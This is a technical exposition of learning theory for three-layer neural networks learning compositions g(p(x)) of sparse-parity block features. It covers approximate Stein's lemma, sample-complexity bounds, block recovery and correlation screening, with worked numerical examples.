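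The best degree-3 fit to h is thus exactly 2.8p. It predicts the labels poorly, but it recovers the hidden feature p up to a constant factor. For the input from the first section, where seven block products are +1 and three are −1, p(x) = 4/√10 ≈ 1.26 and the label is 2.02. The fit gives 2.8p(x) ≈ 3.54, which is far from the label, but dividing it by 2.8 gives exactly p(x).

The remainder makes p harder to estimate because it acts as noise in the labels during stage 1. If we treat it as independent noise, least squares with 4,526 coefficients and n examples has an extra squared error of about 4.32 × 4,526/(n − 4,526). With 27,000 examples, this is 0.87, and the fit has a correlation of about 0.95 with p. With 100,000 examples, the correlation is about 0.99.

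Before this theorem, Allen-Zhu and Li had studied targets of the form p + ε·g(p), in which the hidden feature p appears directly and the composed part is a small addition. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2019 paper guarantees learning such targets only down to an error of order ε⁴. A composed target can have a similar form even without an explicit linear term. The calculation for p³ shows that it equals a multiple of p plus terms of much higher degree.

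### The same calculation on Gaussian inputs

Gaussian inputs change the coefficients. The cube of a single block product is now x₁³x₂³x₃³, and since each x³ has a degree-1 part of 3x, its degree-3 part is 27x₁x₂x₃. The degree-3 part of p³ then becomes

(3 + 24/L)·p,

and there is still no part of lower degree. With ten blocks the factor is 5.4, almost twice its limit of 3. It comes within 10% of the limit only at L = 80, or d = 240. The fit remains an exact multiple of p, so stage 1 still finds the right feature, but the large-d theory describes small Gaussian problems less well than it describes small ±1 problems.

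The exact proportionality depends on the weights being equal. If they differ, the factor for block i is 3 − 2λᵢ²/L on ±1 inputs and 3 + 24λᵢ²/L on Gaussian inputs. Suppose one block carries half the variance of p, so that λᵢ² = L/2, and the rest is spread over many small blocks. On Gaussian inputs, the large block gets a factor of 15 and the small ones about 3. The fit exaggerates the large block fivefold relative to the small ones, and no function of the fit's output alone could recover p. The theorem therefore requires balanced weights, since the factors differ only by an amount of order 1/L when the weights are bounded.

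### Stein's lemma

For a general link function g, the factor in front of p comes from a classical identity. Stein's lemma says that a standard Gaussian variable z satisfies

E[z·g(z)] = E[g′(z)]

for any smooth g that doesn't grow too fast. It follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the Gaussian density φ(z) is −zφ(z). With g(z) = z³, the left side is the average of z⁴ and the right side is the average of 3z², and both are 3.

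Because p has average square 1, the amount of p contained in h is the average of p(x)h(x), which equals the average of p·g(p). Since p is a sum of independent terms, none of which dominates, its distribution is close to that of a standard Gaussian z when L is large, by the central limit theorem. The average of p·g(p) is therefore close to E[z·g(z)], which equals E[g′(z)] by Stein's lemma. On ±1 inputs with ten blocks and the cubic link, the average of p⁴ is 2.8, compared with the Gaussian value of 3.

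We also need h_low, the part of h up to degree k, to contain nothing except a multiple of p. Let r be another polynomial of degree at most k that has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with p. For most choices of r, the pair (p, r) is approximately jointly Gaussian, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. The average of r·g(p) is then close to the average of r times the average of g(p), which is 0 because r has mean 0. If this held for every r, h_low would be about E[g′(z)]·p.

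Lemma 2 of Wang and colleagues makes the claim precise:

- The degree-k part of h differs from E[g′(z)]·p by a function whose root mean square is at most of order d^(−1/2).
- The part of h below degree k has a root mean square of order d^(−1/2) or less.

They call the result an approximate Stein's lemma. Nichani, Damian and Lee proved an earlier version for quadratic features in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023).

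### What the full proof adds

The argument from independence works for most polynomials r, and this isn't enough. There are about d^k/k! independent directions in which h could have a small component, and many small components might add up to a large one. For some r the argument is also plainly inaccurate at moderate d. Take Gaussian inputs with d = 30 and

r(x) = (x₁² + … + x₃₀² − 30)/√60,

which measures how long the input vector is. This r is uncorrelated with p, but the two aren't independent. Longer inputs tend to have larger products, so p² tends to be large when r is. In fact the degree-2 part of p² is √(18/d)·r, or 0.77r at d = 30. For the link g(z) = z + z² − 1, which meets all the conditions of the theorem, this unwanted component accounts for a mean square of 0.6, compared with 1 for p itself. At d = 3,000 it has shrunk to 0.006.

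The example also shows that the rate d^(−1/2) in Lemma 2 cannot be improved for general links. The square of this rate is of order 1/d, and more samples don't reduce it, which is consistent with the theorem's restriction to α < 1.

The full proof expands each power p^w into products of w block terms and sorts the products by how many blocks appear exactly once in each. It doesn't use the central limit theorem.

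A product in which two or more blocks each occur once, such as x₁x₂x₃ · x₄x₅x₆ · x₇x₈x₉, has degree at least 2k in the Hermite expansion and contributes nothing to the fit.

If exactly one block occurs once, the degree-k part of the product is that block's term multiplied by the average of everything else. These products supply the multiple of p. For odd w, the main contribution comes from products in which all the other blocks occur exactly twice. Counting them gives the factor 1 · 3 · 5 ⋯ w, which equals the average slope of z^w under a Gaussian, in agreement with Stein's lemma. The factor is 3 for w = 3 and 15 for w = 5. For even w, the other blocks cannot all occur twice, so each block's term has a coefficient of order at most 1/L. Because the L terms are independent, their sum has a root mean square of order at most L^(−1/2).

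In the remaining products, every block occurs at least twice, so each product involves at most w/2 different blocks. This limits the number of such products to about L^(w/2), and the definition of p multiplies their sum by 1/L^(w/2). When w is odd, each product has at most (w − 1)/2 different blocks, so the sum is smaller by a factor of √L. When w is even, most of these products consist of squares of w/2 different blocks. Their degree-k parts have mean 0 and are independent whenever the products share no block, so they largely cancel, and the sum is again smaller by a factor of √L. The error is therefore of order L^(−1/2), which is the d^(−1/2) of the lemma because L is proportional to d.

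The proof handles all the directions r together. It uses the disjoint blocks twice, first to determine the degree of a product and then to show that the leftover terms cancel.

### Stage 2 as a fit in one variable

After stage 1, the network computes a number t = f(x) close to C·p(x), where C is E[g′(z)] in the limit and 2.8 in the ±1 example. The residual link already sends t to the output, so the second layer has to add the label minus t, which is g(t/C) − t. In the example, this is t³/21.95 − t. At t = 3.54 it equals −1.52, which brings the output down to the correct label of 2.02.

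Each second-layer neuron computes ReLU(t + bᵢ) or ReLU(−t + bᵢ), which is 0 on one side of a bend and rises in a straight line on the other. A weighted sum of these functions is a piecewise linear curve. Training c sets the slopes, but the random shifts bᵢ fix the positions of the bends. Wang and colleagues therefore require the shifts to come from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t-distribution with more than eight degrees of freedom, so that some bends fall in the outer region where p(x) rarely falls but g is steep. With m₂ = d^α neurons, the curve's squared error is about 1/m₂ = d^(−α), up to logarithmic factors.

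An error in f(x) also causes an error in the label. Since g is a polynomial, it can magnify differences when p is large. But by hypercontractivity, the resulting squared error in h is at most a constant times the squared error in f, so stage 2 does not increase the error's order in d.

For a fixed accuracy, the number of samples this stage needs doesn't grow with any power of d, because the curve depends on a single variable whose spread stays the same as d grows. In the ±1 example with an exact f, p has only eleven possible values, from −10/√10 to 10/√10. In a thousand examples, each of the nine inner values appears about ten times or more on average, and the two outermost values together make up only 0.2% of inputs. The theorem uses as many examples for the second stage as for the first, but this is for convenience.

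Nearly all the samples therefore go into finding p. Once the network has found it, learning a different function of p takes few extra samples. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (Fu, Nichani and colleagues, 2024) applies this to transfer learning, for targets that combine r hidden quadratic features. It shows that after learning the features from one target, the network can learn another polynomial of the same features from a number of extra samples that depends on r and the polynomial's degree but not on d.

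Learning the hidden features also takes the most samples in a method that doesn't use gradient descent. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, consider targets with d^ε hidden features of degree k, a quadratic combination of those features, and a one-variable function on top. They estimate the features from the leading eigenvectors of a large matrix built from the labels and inputs. Each feature has about d^k coefficients, so counting parameters suggests that learning all the features takes about d^(k+ε) samples. The quadratic combination has only about d^(2ε) parameters, and the last level is again a regression in one variable, for which the number of samples doesn't grow as a power of d. In their simulations with k = 2 and √d features, the error drops near the predicted d^2.5 samples. They prove bounds for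 parts of the procedure when ε is below 1/3, but the claim that the eigenvectors recover the features still depends on a conjecture.

### Quadratic features, with d² or d⁴ samples

For k = 2 the theorem covers a wider class of features than the definition with blocks suggests. A quadratic feature has the form

p(x) = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where A is a symmetric matrix. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so p is always a weighted sum of squares of measurements along perpendicular directions. The separate terms that the theorem requires are therefore there automatically. A sum of two-variable parities is a special case, since x₁x₂ is half the difference between the squares of (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

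Wang and colleagues require the diagonal entries of A to add up to 0, the squares of all its entries to add up to 1, and every eigenvalue to be at most a constant times 1/√d in absolute value. The eigenvalue condition plays the same role as the balanced weights. About d² samples are then enough to learn g(p(x)), and d^(2+3α) samples are enough for an error of order d^(−α). No method can do better in general, because an arbitrary symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries to determine.

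The earlier theorem of Nichani and colleagues needs about d⁴ samples for quadratic features, rather than d². At d = 30, ignoring constants, that is 810,000 samples instead of 900. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere, and their network has no bottleneck, so each neuron in the second hidden layer has its own incoming weights. As in the later paper, the first layer stays random and the output layer takes many training steps. The middle weights, however, start at 0 and take only one large gradient step.

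To see what this single step produces, consider the gradient at the start. All predictions are 0, so the gradient is an average of labels multiplied by first-layer outputs. After the step, the network depends on a new input x only through

φ(x) = η · (1/n) · Σᵢ h(xᵢ)K(xᵢ, x),

where η is set by the step size and K is the kernel of the random first layer. This function adds up the training labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to x. With unlimited data, averaging against K multiplies the degree-j part of h by a factor of order at most d^(−j). The degree-2 part, which is approximately a multiple of p, shrinks to a size of order d^(−2).

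The average label over n training examples differs from its true mean of 0 by about 1/√n. If the first layer has a constant component, as it does with ReLU neurons, the kernel doesn't shrink this error. The signal has size d^(−2), so it exceeds the error only if n is larger than about d⁴. Increasing the step size η doesn't help, because η multiplies both the signal and the error.

Gradient descent can correct such errors over many steps. At the second step, the gradient uses the differences between the labels and the current predictions instead of the labels themselves. A wrong constant shows up in these differences, and the next steps remove it quickly because the kernel gives constants a large weight. Meanwhile, the degree-2 part keeps growing until it fits the data. The result is the ridge regression solution, whose accuracy depends on having enough examples to determine a quadratic polynomial,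 about d². According to Wang and colleagues, a single step recovers the feature only weakly, while many steps extract it completely.

The single-step analysis still has the advantage that the link function need not be a polynomial. Nichani and colleagues require only that its slope be at most 1 in absolute value and that it meet mild conditions, such as having a nonzero average slope. They can therefore compare three-layer and two-layer networks on the target ReLU(p(x)) minus a constant, with a suitable matrix A. Their three-layer network learns this target from about d⁴ samples, up to an error of order d^(−1/6). To reach the same accuracy, a two-layer network would need a width or a largest weight that grows faster than any power of d.

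Fu and colleagues also train the middle layer with a single step, and again need about d⁴ samples. With several quadratic features, a middle layer that starts at exactly 0 would move in only one direction and pick up a single combination of them. They therefore start the middle weights at small random values, so that different neurons respond to different combinations and together cover all the features.

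## Does the network find the blocks, or only fit the polynomial?

After stage 1, the bottleneck value in Wang and colleagues' network is close to a multiple of p(x). On ±1 inputs, p can be written as a sum of parities in only one way, so a function that equals p everywhere determines all the blocks. But no training step explicitly identifies the blocks, and a function that is only close to p may leave some of them out.

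### What the blocks do in the proof

Stage 1 works because the error on h equals the error on its low-degree part plus a constant. Wang and colleagues prove this identity for any function h with a finite average square. Their bounds on width and sample size depend on the degree and size of h and require its part below degree k to be small, but they don't depend on which degree-k coefficients are nonzero.

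In the thirty-input example, we could replace p by a cubic without blocks, using a coin toss to give each of the 4,060 triples the coefficient +1/√4,060 or −1/√4,060, about 0.016 in size. If the labels were a multiple of this cubic plus a high-degree remainder with the same variance as before, stage 1 would fit that multiple about as accurately from the same number of examples. This is because, for a fixed number of examples, the rough error estimate for least squares depends only on the number of coefficients, 4,526, and the variance of the remainder, 4.32.

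The proof uses the blocks only in the approximate Stein's lemma, where they make p behave much like a Gaussian variable. They ensure that stage 1 fits the right polynomial, but they don't make the fitting easier.

For k = 2, the theorem even applies when the blocks are ambiguous. Take the four perpendicular directions

u = (x₁ + x₃)/√2, v = (x₂ + x₄)/√2, u′ = (x₁ − x₃)/√2, v′ = (x₂ − x₄)/√2.

Expanding the products gives uv + u′v′ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Both pairings are therefore correct in the rotated version of the problem, and no amount of data can distinguish them, but the network still learns the function. For k ≥ 3, p determines its blocks uniquely, apart from the order and signs of the directions.

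### Is this feature learning?

Wang and colleagues count this as feature learning because the network as a whole adapts to the target, even though each stage is a kernel method. By "feature" they mean p. Nichani and colleagues use the word in the same sense when they call the scalar φ(x) in their network "the learned feature", because the trained network is a function of φ(x) alone.

A sceptic can reply that the first-layer weights never change. In the thirty-input example, each of the 27,000 or more neurons has random weights on all thirty inputs. On average, the three inputs of a block account for a tenth of a neuron's squared weight. The chance that even one of 27,000 neurons has 90% of its squared weight on a single block is below one in ten million. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* reserves the term "feature learning" for results in which training modifies the initial features,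 and excludes results that reduce learning to a convex problem over predefined features. Stage 1 on its own is a result of the excluded kind.

Networks that do find a block in their first layer look quite different. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) studies a network with one hidden layer and activation z^k that classifies inputs by a single parity of k variables. The theorem describes the networks that separate the two classes by the largest margin for a given size of weights. In every such network, each active neuron has non-zero weights on exactly the k relevant inputs, all equal in absolute value. A network trained by gradient descent with a matching weight penalty came close to this solution. For k = 3, four neurons are enough, because

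(a + b + c)³ − (a + b − c)³ − (a − b + c)³ − (−a + b + c)³ = 24abc.

Ten blocks would take forty such neurons, and anyone could read the blocks directly from their weights.

Much of the disagreement depends on which layer one looks at. Before training, f is 0, so each second-layer neuron gives the same output for every input. After stage 1, f(x) is close to p(x), and each second-layer neuron is a function of f(x). These features have changed completely, and the labels determined how, so the paper's description is accurate for this layer. The first layer is as random as it was at the start. Between the two layers, the network has learned to compute a single number, f(x), and no neuron computes the product of a block.

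Fu and colleagues study targets with several quadratic features. They note that the 2023 theorems require the link function to have a substantial linear part, and that under this assumption a network may learn only the dominant linear combination of the features. If we count each block product as a feature, p is exactly such a combination. Fu and colleagues instead assume that the linear part is nearly zero, and prove that their network then recovers the whole space spanned by the features. Their theorem doesn't establish whether a network finds the blocks in a sum of sparse parities, because it requires far fewer features than inputs and recovers only the span, not the individual features.

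*The Computational Advantage of Depth* describes the frozen first layer as a limitation of the earlier theorems and trains that layer instead. For targets that depend on d^ε hidden directions, with ε < 1, its three-layer network first recovers those directions from about d^(1+ε) samples. For a sum with L = d/k blocks, finding the span of the directions would give no information about how they are grouped.

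For a target of the form g(p(x)), the later layers need only p(x), not the grouping. They need more than p(x) if the target uses some blocks separately. Suppose we add the product of the first two blocks, x₁x₂⋯x₆, to h. For the input in the first section, the first block has product −1 and the second +1, so the extra term is −1. Another input may also have seven positive and three negative blocks, and therefore the same p(x), but if its first two blocks are both positive, its extra term is +1. A network that has reduced the input to p(x) can't distinguish these two inputs.

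In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) require, as a separate condition for learning a deep target layer by layer, that a layer learn features later layers can reuse as well as fit the values of its part of the target. These need not always be the true features, but in the paper's Boolean example, where higher terms are products of lower ones, the earlier layers have to identify the correct sets of variables.

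### How many blocks a small error can hide

A predictor that omits block i and gets everything else right has a mean squared error of λᵢ²/L. The errors from different blocks add up, because their products are uncorrelated. With all weights equal to 1, omitting M blocks costs M/L. An error of at most d^(−α) therefore leaves room for

M = L · d^(−α) = d^(1−α)/k

missing blocks. For k = 3 and α = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers are as follows:

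| Inputs d | Blocks L | Permitted error | Blocks that can be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.058 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.018 | 18 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 0.0058 | 57 |

The share of missing blocks tends to 0, but their number grows without limit for every α that the theorem allows, because α must be less than 1. To rule out even one missing block, the error would have to fall below the smallest λᵢ²/L, which is at most of order 1/d. The theorem's bound shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/d. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound, d^(−α), for f(x) as an estimate of the multiple of p, so looking at the bottleneck instead of the output doesn't rule out a missing block either.

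The guarantee permits a network to lose blocks in this way, but this calculation doesn't show that networks do so in practice. Stage 1 treats all triples of inputs alike, so its errors should be spread thinly over thousands of coefficients, which is much less harmful.

### Reading the blocks off the coefficients

If the first-layer activation is the cube, the coefficient of x_a x_b x_c in f, for three different inputs a, b and c, is

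6 · Σⱼ uⱼ wⱼₐ wⱼ_b wⱼ_c,

where the sum runs over all first-layer neurons. One can also estimate it by averaging f(x)·x_a x_b x_c over random inputs, which requires no further labels. In the thirty-input example, we would compute all 4,060 coefficients and pick the ten largest in absolute value. The ten true ones should be close to 2.8/√10, about 0.89, and the other 4,050 close to 0. There is even a built-in check, because the ten triples must not overlap.

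This procedure works if the error in every coefficient is less than 0.44, which is half the gap. In general, the tolerance is C·|λ|/(2√L), where C is the factor in front of p and |λ| is the smallest absolute weight. For weights of comparable size, the tolerance shrinks like 1/√d.

On ±1 inputs, the mean squared error of f is the sum of the squared errors of its coefficients. In the worst case, the entire error is in a single coefficient, so only a total below 0.44², about 0.2, guarantees that we find every block. With 27,000 examples, the rough estimate for the total was 0.87, more than four times this limit. But spread over 4,526 coefficients, that is a typical error of √(0.87/4,526), about 0.014, which is less than a sixtieth of the size of the true coefficients.

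The blocks would be easy to find in a fit whose error is still 11% of the variance, 2.8p. We can infer little about block identification from the average error unless we also know how the error is distributed. In this example, the network has fitted the polynomial well enough for an outside observer to identify every block, even though no part of the network identifies them.

Rotated blocks are harder to identify from the coefficients. With Gaussian inputs, thirty variables give 4,960 degree-3 terms. If the directions are random, p is spread over all these terms, with a typical coefficient of about 0.014 instead of 0.32, and no threshold on the coefficients separates out the blocks. Finding them would require decomposing the whole array of coefficients into products along perpendicular directions.

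Ren and colleagues train networks of logarithmic depth so that the products in the target can be read directly from the weights. Each unit in a layer computes a product of at most D quantities, taken from the inputs and the previous layer's outputs. Training fits the weights one at a time and sets a weight to 0 if its absolute value is at most κ/2^(D+1), where κ is a lower bound on the target's non-zero coefficients. The weights that remain correspond to the products in the target.

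On ±1 inputs, their guarantee covers p³, with D = 3, because each of its nine-variable terms is a product of three blocks. But when p³ is scaled to variance 1, the sufficient number of samples per layer grows like d⁴². The proof is general and does not use the special form of p³, so the method may well succeed with far fewer samples.

### The 2023 simulations

Wang and colleagues also tested the network under more ordinary training. The hidden feature was

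p(x) = λ₁h₃(x₁) + … + λ_d h₃(x_d),

where h₃ is the degree-3 Hermite polynomial and each λᵢ is +1/√d or −1/√d at random. The link function was a multiple of z³, scaled so that the labels had an average square of 1. They used d = 16, 24, 32 and 40 Gaussian inputs, d² neurons in the first layer and 1,000 in the second. The architecture was the one in the theorem, with the cube as the first activation. They trained all the weights together, including the first-layer directions, until convergence with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. They set the scale of the initial weights by a scheme called μP, which is designed to let even very wide networks change their features.

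For each d they varied the number of samples and measured the test error and the correlation between f(x) and p(x) on test inputs. The test error came close to zero at roughly d³ samples, which is 4,096 for the smallest network and 64,000 for the largest. As the number of samples grew past d³, the correlation approached 1. The simulations are a fairly weak test of the exponent because the range of d is narrow. Between d = 16 and d = 40, d³ grows by a factor of 15.6 and d^2.5 by a factor of 9.9. But the simulations clearly show that the network needs far fewer than d⁹ samples, which would be about 69 billion at d = 16.

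The experiments also support a stronger kind of feature learning than the theorem does. With 16 inputs, the first layer had 256 neurons, while a general cubic form in 16 variables has 816 coefficients. If the first-layer directions had stayed random, even the best weighted sum of the neurons would have captured less than half of the variance of p on average. With 40 inputs, there were 1,600 neurons for 11,480 coefficients, and the best weighted sum would have captured at most about a fifth. A correlation near 1 was therefore possible only because training moved the first-layer directions. The paper reports only the correlation between f and p, so it is unknown where those directions ended up.

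Joint training may also reach a low error in a different way from the two-stage algorithm. The algorithm never corrects any error left in f after stage 1. Allen-Zhu and Li warn in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) that this can be a serious obstacle, because a later layer that receives only the inaccurate feature may be unable to repair it. In their follow-up, *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), training the higher layers together with the lower ones improves the lower layers' features. The corrections are small because those features are already close to the true ones.

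This could work for p³ because the outer layers, once they have learned the cube, can account for the nine-variable remainder. That remainder would otherwise act as noise. The labels contain no other noise, so the first part of the network can then correct its coefficients. The simulations are consistent with this explanation, although they weren't designed to test it.

They can't show whether a network finds blocks of several variables, because each term of this p depends on a single input. The theory treats such terms and products like x₁x₂x₃ in the same way when the first layer is frozen and rotationally symmetric, but the two cases may differ when the first layer is trained. Suppose a neuron computes h₃(⟨v, x⟩) for a direction v of length 1. Its correlation with h₃(x₁) is v₁³, which is already 0.51 at v₁ = 0.8, when the neuron points only partly towards x₁. Its correlation with x₁x₂x₃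 is √6·v₁v₂v₃, which is 0 unless all three weights are non-zero and is at most about 0.47.

### Block recovery as a missing measurement

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to measure block recovery on a sum of parities over disjoint blocks. The margin-maximization paper examines the trained weights, but for a single parity. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) trains two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on parities of hidden variables, repeating each run five times. It reports how many fresh samples the networks need before the test error falls below 0.05, but not which variables they found.

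This shortcut is sensible for a single parity, because a network with a test error below 5% must depend on all of the parity's variables. But for a sum of equally weighted blocks, a threshold of 5% of the variance would let a predictor omit one block in twenty.

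## How many samples does it take to identify the blocks?

In the thirty-input example, stage 1 of the three-layer network uses somewhat more than 27,000 examples to estimate 4,526 coefficients, only ten of which are nonzero. Finding only which variables belong together is a much smaller problem.

### Counting the partitions

There are 30! ways to write thirty variables in a row. If we cut the row into ten triples, neither the order within a triple nor the order of the triples matters, so the number of different partitions is

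30! / ((3!)¹⁰ · 10!) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸.

Singling out one of them takes log₂(1.2 × 10¹⁸), or about 60, bits of information.

Suppose the labels are exact values of p on random ±1 inputs, and the learner knows that all the weights equal 1. A label then has eleven possible values. It carries 2.7 bits on average, less than log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5, because the middle values are much more common than the extreme ones. Since 60/2.7 is a little over 22, the learner needs at least 23 labels.

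The true minimum is higher, because part of each label is predictable. Multiplying all ten block products gives the product of all thirty inputs, whatever the partition, so the input alone determines whether the number of negative blocks is even or odd. The input in the first section had nine −1s, so the number of negative blocks had to be odd, and it was three. This removes exactly one of the 2.7 bits per label, leaving 1.7, which raises the minimum to about 36 samples.

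If computing time doesn't matter, 45 random labels are enough to identify the blocks. Most wrong partitions share no block with the true one, and such a partition predicts the correct label about 35% of the time. The chance that it gets all 45 labels right is about 4 × 10⁻²¹, so even with 1.2 × 10¹⁸ partitions, the expected number that do so is only about 0.005. Partitions close to the true one are harder to rule out. If we swap one variable between two blocks, the prediction is still right 75% of the time, but there are only 405 such partitions, and the expected number that fit all 45 labels is 0.001. With the intermediate cases included, the chance that any wrong partition fits all 45 labels stays below 1%. However, the learner has to check 1.2 × 10¹⁸ partitions to find the one that fits.

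For general d and k, Stirling's formula gives about (1 − 1/k) · d · log₂ d bits for the partition. The sum of the L block products has a spread of √L, so a label carries about ½ log₂ d bits. Dividing one by the other gives a minimum of about

2(1 − 1/k) · d

labels, or 4d/3 for k = 3. This approximation is good only for large d. It gives 40 instead of 36 at d = 30, and 4,000 instead of 3,820 at d = 3,000.

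The count is the same if the labels are values of p³, because a learner that knows the link function can recover p by taking cube roots. With g(z) = z², the learner could not recover the sign of p from a label, so each label would carry less information.

*Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for sparse polynomials by counting possible answers instead of measuring average information. This argument also covers learners that choose each input after seeing the earlier labels. In the thirty-input example, each input leaves at most six possible labels, so n labels allow at most 6ⁿ sequences of answers. To distinguish 1.2 × 10¹⁸ partitions, n must be at least 24. Choosing the inputs can therefore save only a few labels compared with random inputs.

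### When one label is enough

On Gaussian inputs, if the learner knows the weights and the blocks are axis-aligned, a single exact label identifies the partition with probability 1, for any d. Different partitions give different polynomials, and two different polynomials have equal values on a random Gaussian input with probability zero. There are only finitely many partitions, so with probability 1 all 1.2 × 10¹⁸ candidate values of p(x) are different.

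The label can do this because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. The candidate values lie within a range of a few units, with typical gaps of around 10⁻¹⁸, so the learner would need the label to about twenty decimal places. A double-precision number has about sixteen digits, which would leave about a hundred partitions to choose from.

A similar effect occurs in linear regression. *High Dimensional Linear Regression using Lattice Basis Reduction* (Gamarnik and Zadik, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers all the unknown coefficients from a single observation if they are fractions with a common denominator and the noise is small. A follow-up, *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2019), also allows certain irrational coefficients when there is no noise. Our problem has a similar form, since √10 · p(x) is a sum of the 4,060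 triple products with coefficients 0 or 1. But Gamarnik and Zadik assume that the numbers multiplying the coefficients are independent, and products that share variables are not.

Sample counts for real-valued labels are thus informative only if the labels have noise or limited precision. If we add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to p, a label carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits, according to Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. For σ² = 0.1 this is 1.73 bits, so the example again needs about 35 labels. Because the information per label no longer grows with d, the minimum number of labels at a fixed noise level grows like d log d instead of d.

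### Correlation screening

A simple method comes close to this minimum without searching through partitions. It is like reading the blocks off the coefficients of f, but it works directly on the labels and needs no trained network. For each of the C(d, k) products of k variables, the learner multiplies the product by the label and averages over the samples. It keeps the products whose average has an absolute value more than half that of a true block.

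In the example with n samples and labels p(x), the average is close to 0.316 for a true block and close to 0 for any other triple. A wrong triple is independent of all ten block products, so its average has a standard deviation of 1/√n.

With 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is 0.032, so the threshold of 0.158 is five standard deviations from zero. If we treat the averages as Gaussian, a wrong triple passes the threshold with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷. There are 4,050 wrong triples, so the chance that any of them passes is about 0.2%. The chance of missing a true block is even smaller. About 1,000 samples are therefore enough to identify all ten blocks.

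If the labels are p³, the true averages are 2.8/√10, about 0.885, and the labels have an average square of 12.16 instead of 1. The signal is 2.8 times as large and the noise about 3.5 times as large, so the same reliability takes about 1,550 samples. The learner needs to know that the labels are cubed only to set the threshold, and it can avoid using a threshold by taking the ten largest averages. By the same approximation, this works 99% of the time with about 500 samples for p and 800 for p³.

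In general, a wrong product passes the threshold with probability at most about 2e^(−n/(8L)). To keep the total chance of a false block below δ, it is enough to have

n = 8L · ln(2C(d, k)/δ).

Since ln C(d, k) is at most k ln d and L = d/k, this is about 8d ln d for a fixed δ and large d. A link function with a non-zero average slope changes only the constant. For the cube, the constant changes by a factor of 1.55 in the example, and this factor tends to 5/3. If the weights differ, n must also be divided by the square of the smallest weight. On Gaussian inputs, some products are very large, which can add further logarithmic factors but no power of d.

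The example requires multiplying a label by a product about four million times. For k = 3, the number of triples grows like d³/6, so the computation takes about d⁴ log d steps. The time is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. Screening also requires the blocks to be axis-aligned, because otherwise the true products aren't on the list. A fully connected network has no such list.

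Much of the reduction in samples comes from discarding coefficients. With 1,000 samples and labels p(x), the 4,060 averages have a total squared error of about 4, four times the variance of p, so a predictor that used all of them would be worse than a constant. Keeping only the ten true ones reduces the error to about 0.01. The standard method before 2021, the Low-Degree Algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan, keeps every coefficient up to the given degree, so it needs about d^k log d samples.

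*Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) proves that, if we keep only the large estimated coefficients, the number of samples needs to grow only like log d for functions of fixed degree with values between −1 and 1, at a fixed mean squared error. This is consistent with the minimum of about 2(1 − 1/k)d labels because p can be as large as √L, so we have to divide it by √L before the result applies. The rescaled function has variance 1/L, so for large d the constant 0 already predicts it with a tiny error. Identifying every block requires an error below 1/L². In their bound, the number of samples grows like the error to the power −(k + 1), so for k = 3 this requirement contributes a factor of L⁸.

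The screening step in their proof needs far fewer samples than the final theorem. It estimates every coefficient to within a chosen precision, and at the precision needed to find the blocks, the number of samples grows like L² log d. In the example, this is about 11,000 samples for 99% reliability. That is about ten times the estimate above because the calculation uses only the largest possible value of p, and p is typically far below that.

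### Sparse polynomials in general

The problem of finding a few non-zero coefficients among many candidates is known as sparse recovery, or compressed sensing. For labels p(x), a theorem by Candès and Plan (2010), in *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing*, gives the same order of samples as the screening calculation. It concerns a vector with N coefficients, of which s differ from zero. The learner observes random linear combinations of them and chooses, among all coefficient vectors that reproduce the observations, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the random features are uncorrelated and have average square 1, this recovers the vector exactly from about

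μ · s · log N

observations, where μ is a limit on the squares of the features. The products of ±1 variables meet these conditions with μ = 1. With s = L and N = C(d, k), the number of samples is of order L log C(d, k), and therefore of order d log d. This method also recovers the weights, whereas screening only estimates them.

Using the theorem to recover all of p³ exactly would take more samples, about d³ log d, because p³ has 130 terms in the example and about L³/6 in general. It is better to look for only the degree-k terms and treat the rest of the label as noise. Candès and Plan give a version of the theorem for noisy observations. They state it for Gaussian noise but note that it also holds for other noise whose correlation with every feature is small. With enough samples, the nine-variable terms satisfy this condition.

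If the learner doesn't know how many variables a term contains, the list of candidates grows from C(d, k) to 2^d products. Then log N is proportional to d, and the same formula gives about d²/k samples instead of d log d. The main difficulty is computing time, because the method has to handle 2^d coefficients.

*Sparse Polynomial Learning and Graph Sketching* (Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm that avoids this long list when the number of terms, s, is small. The algorithm collects the inputs with the largest label. In the example, the largest label is √10, which occurs only when all ten block products are +1. This happens for about one input in 1,024. Each such input gives a linear equation modulo 2 that every block must satisfy. About 25 of these inputs usually reduce the 2³⁰ possible products to the 1,024 that are products of whole blocks. If k = 3 is given, this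 identifies the blocks, because they are the only ten products on the list with three variables. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the right terms by minimizing the sum of the coefficients' absolute values over this short list.

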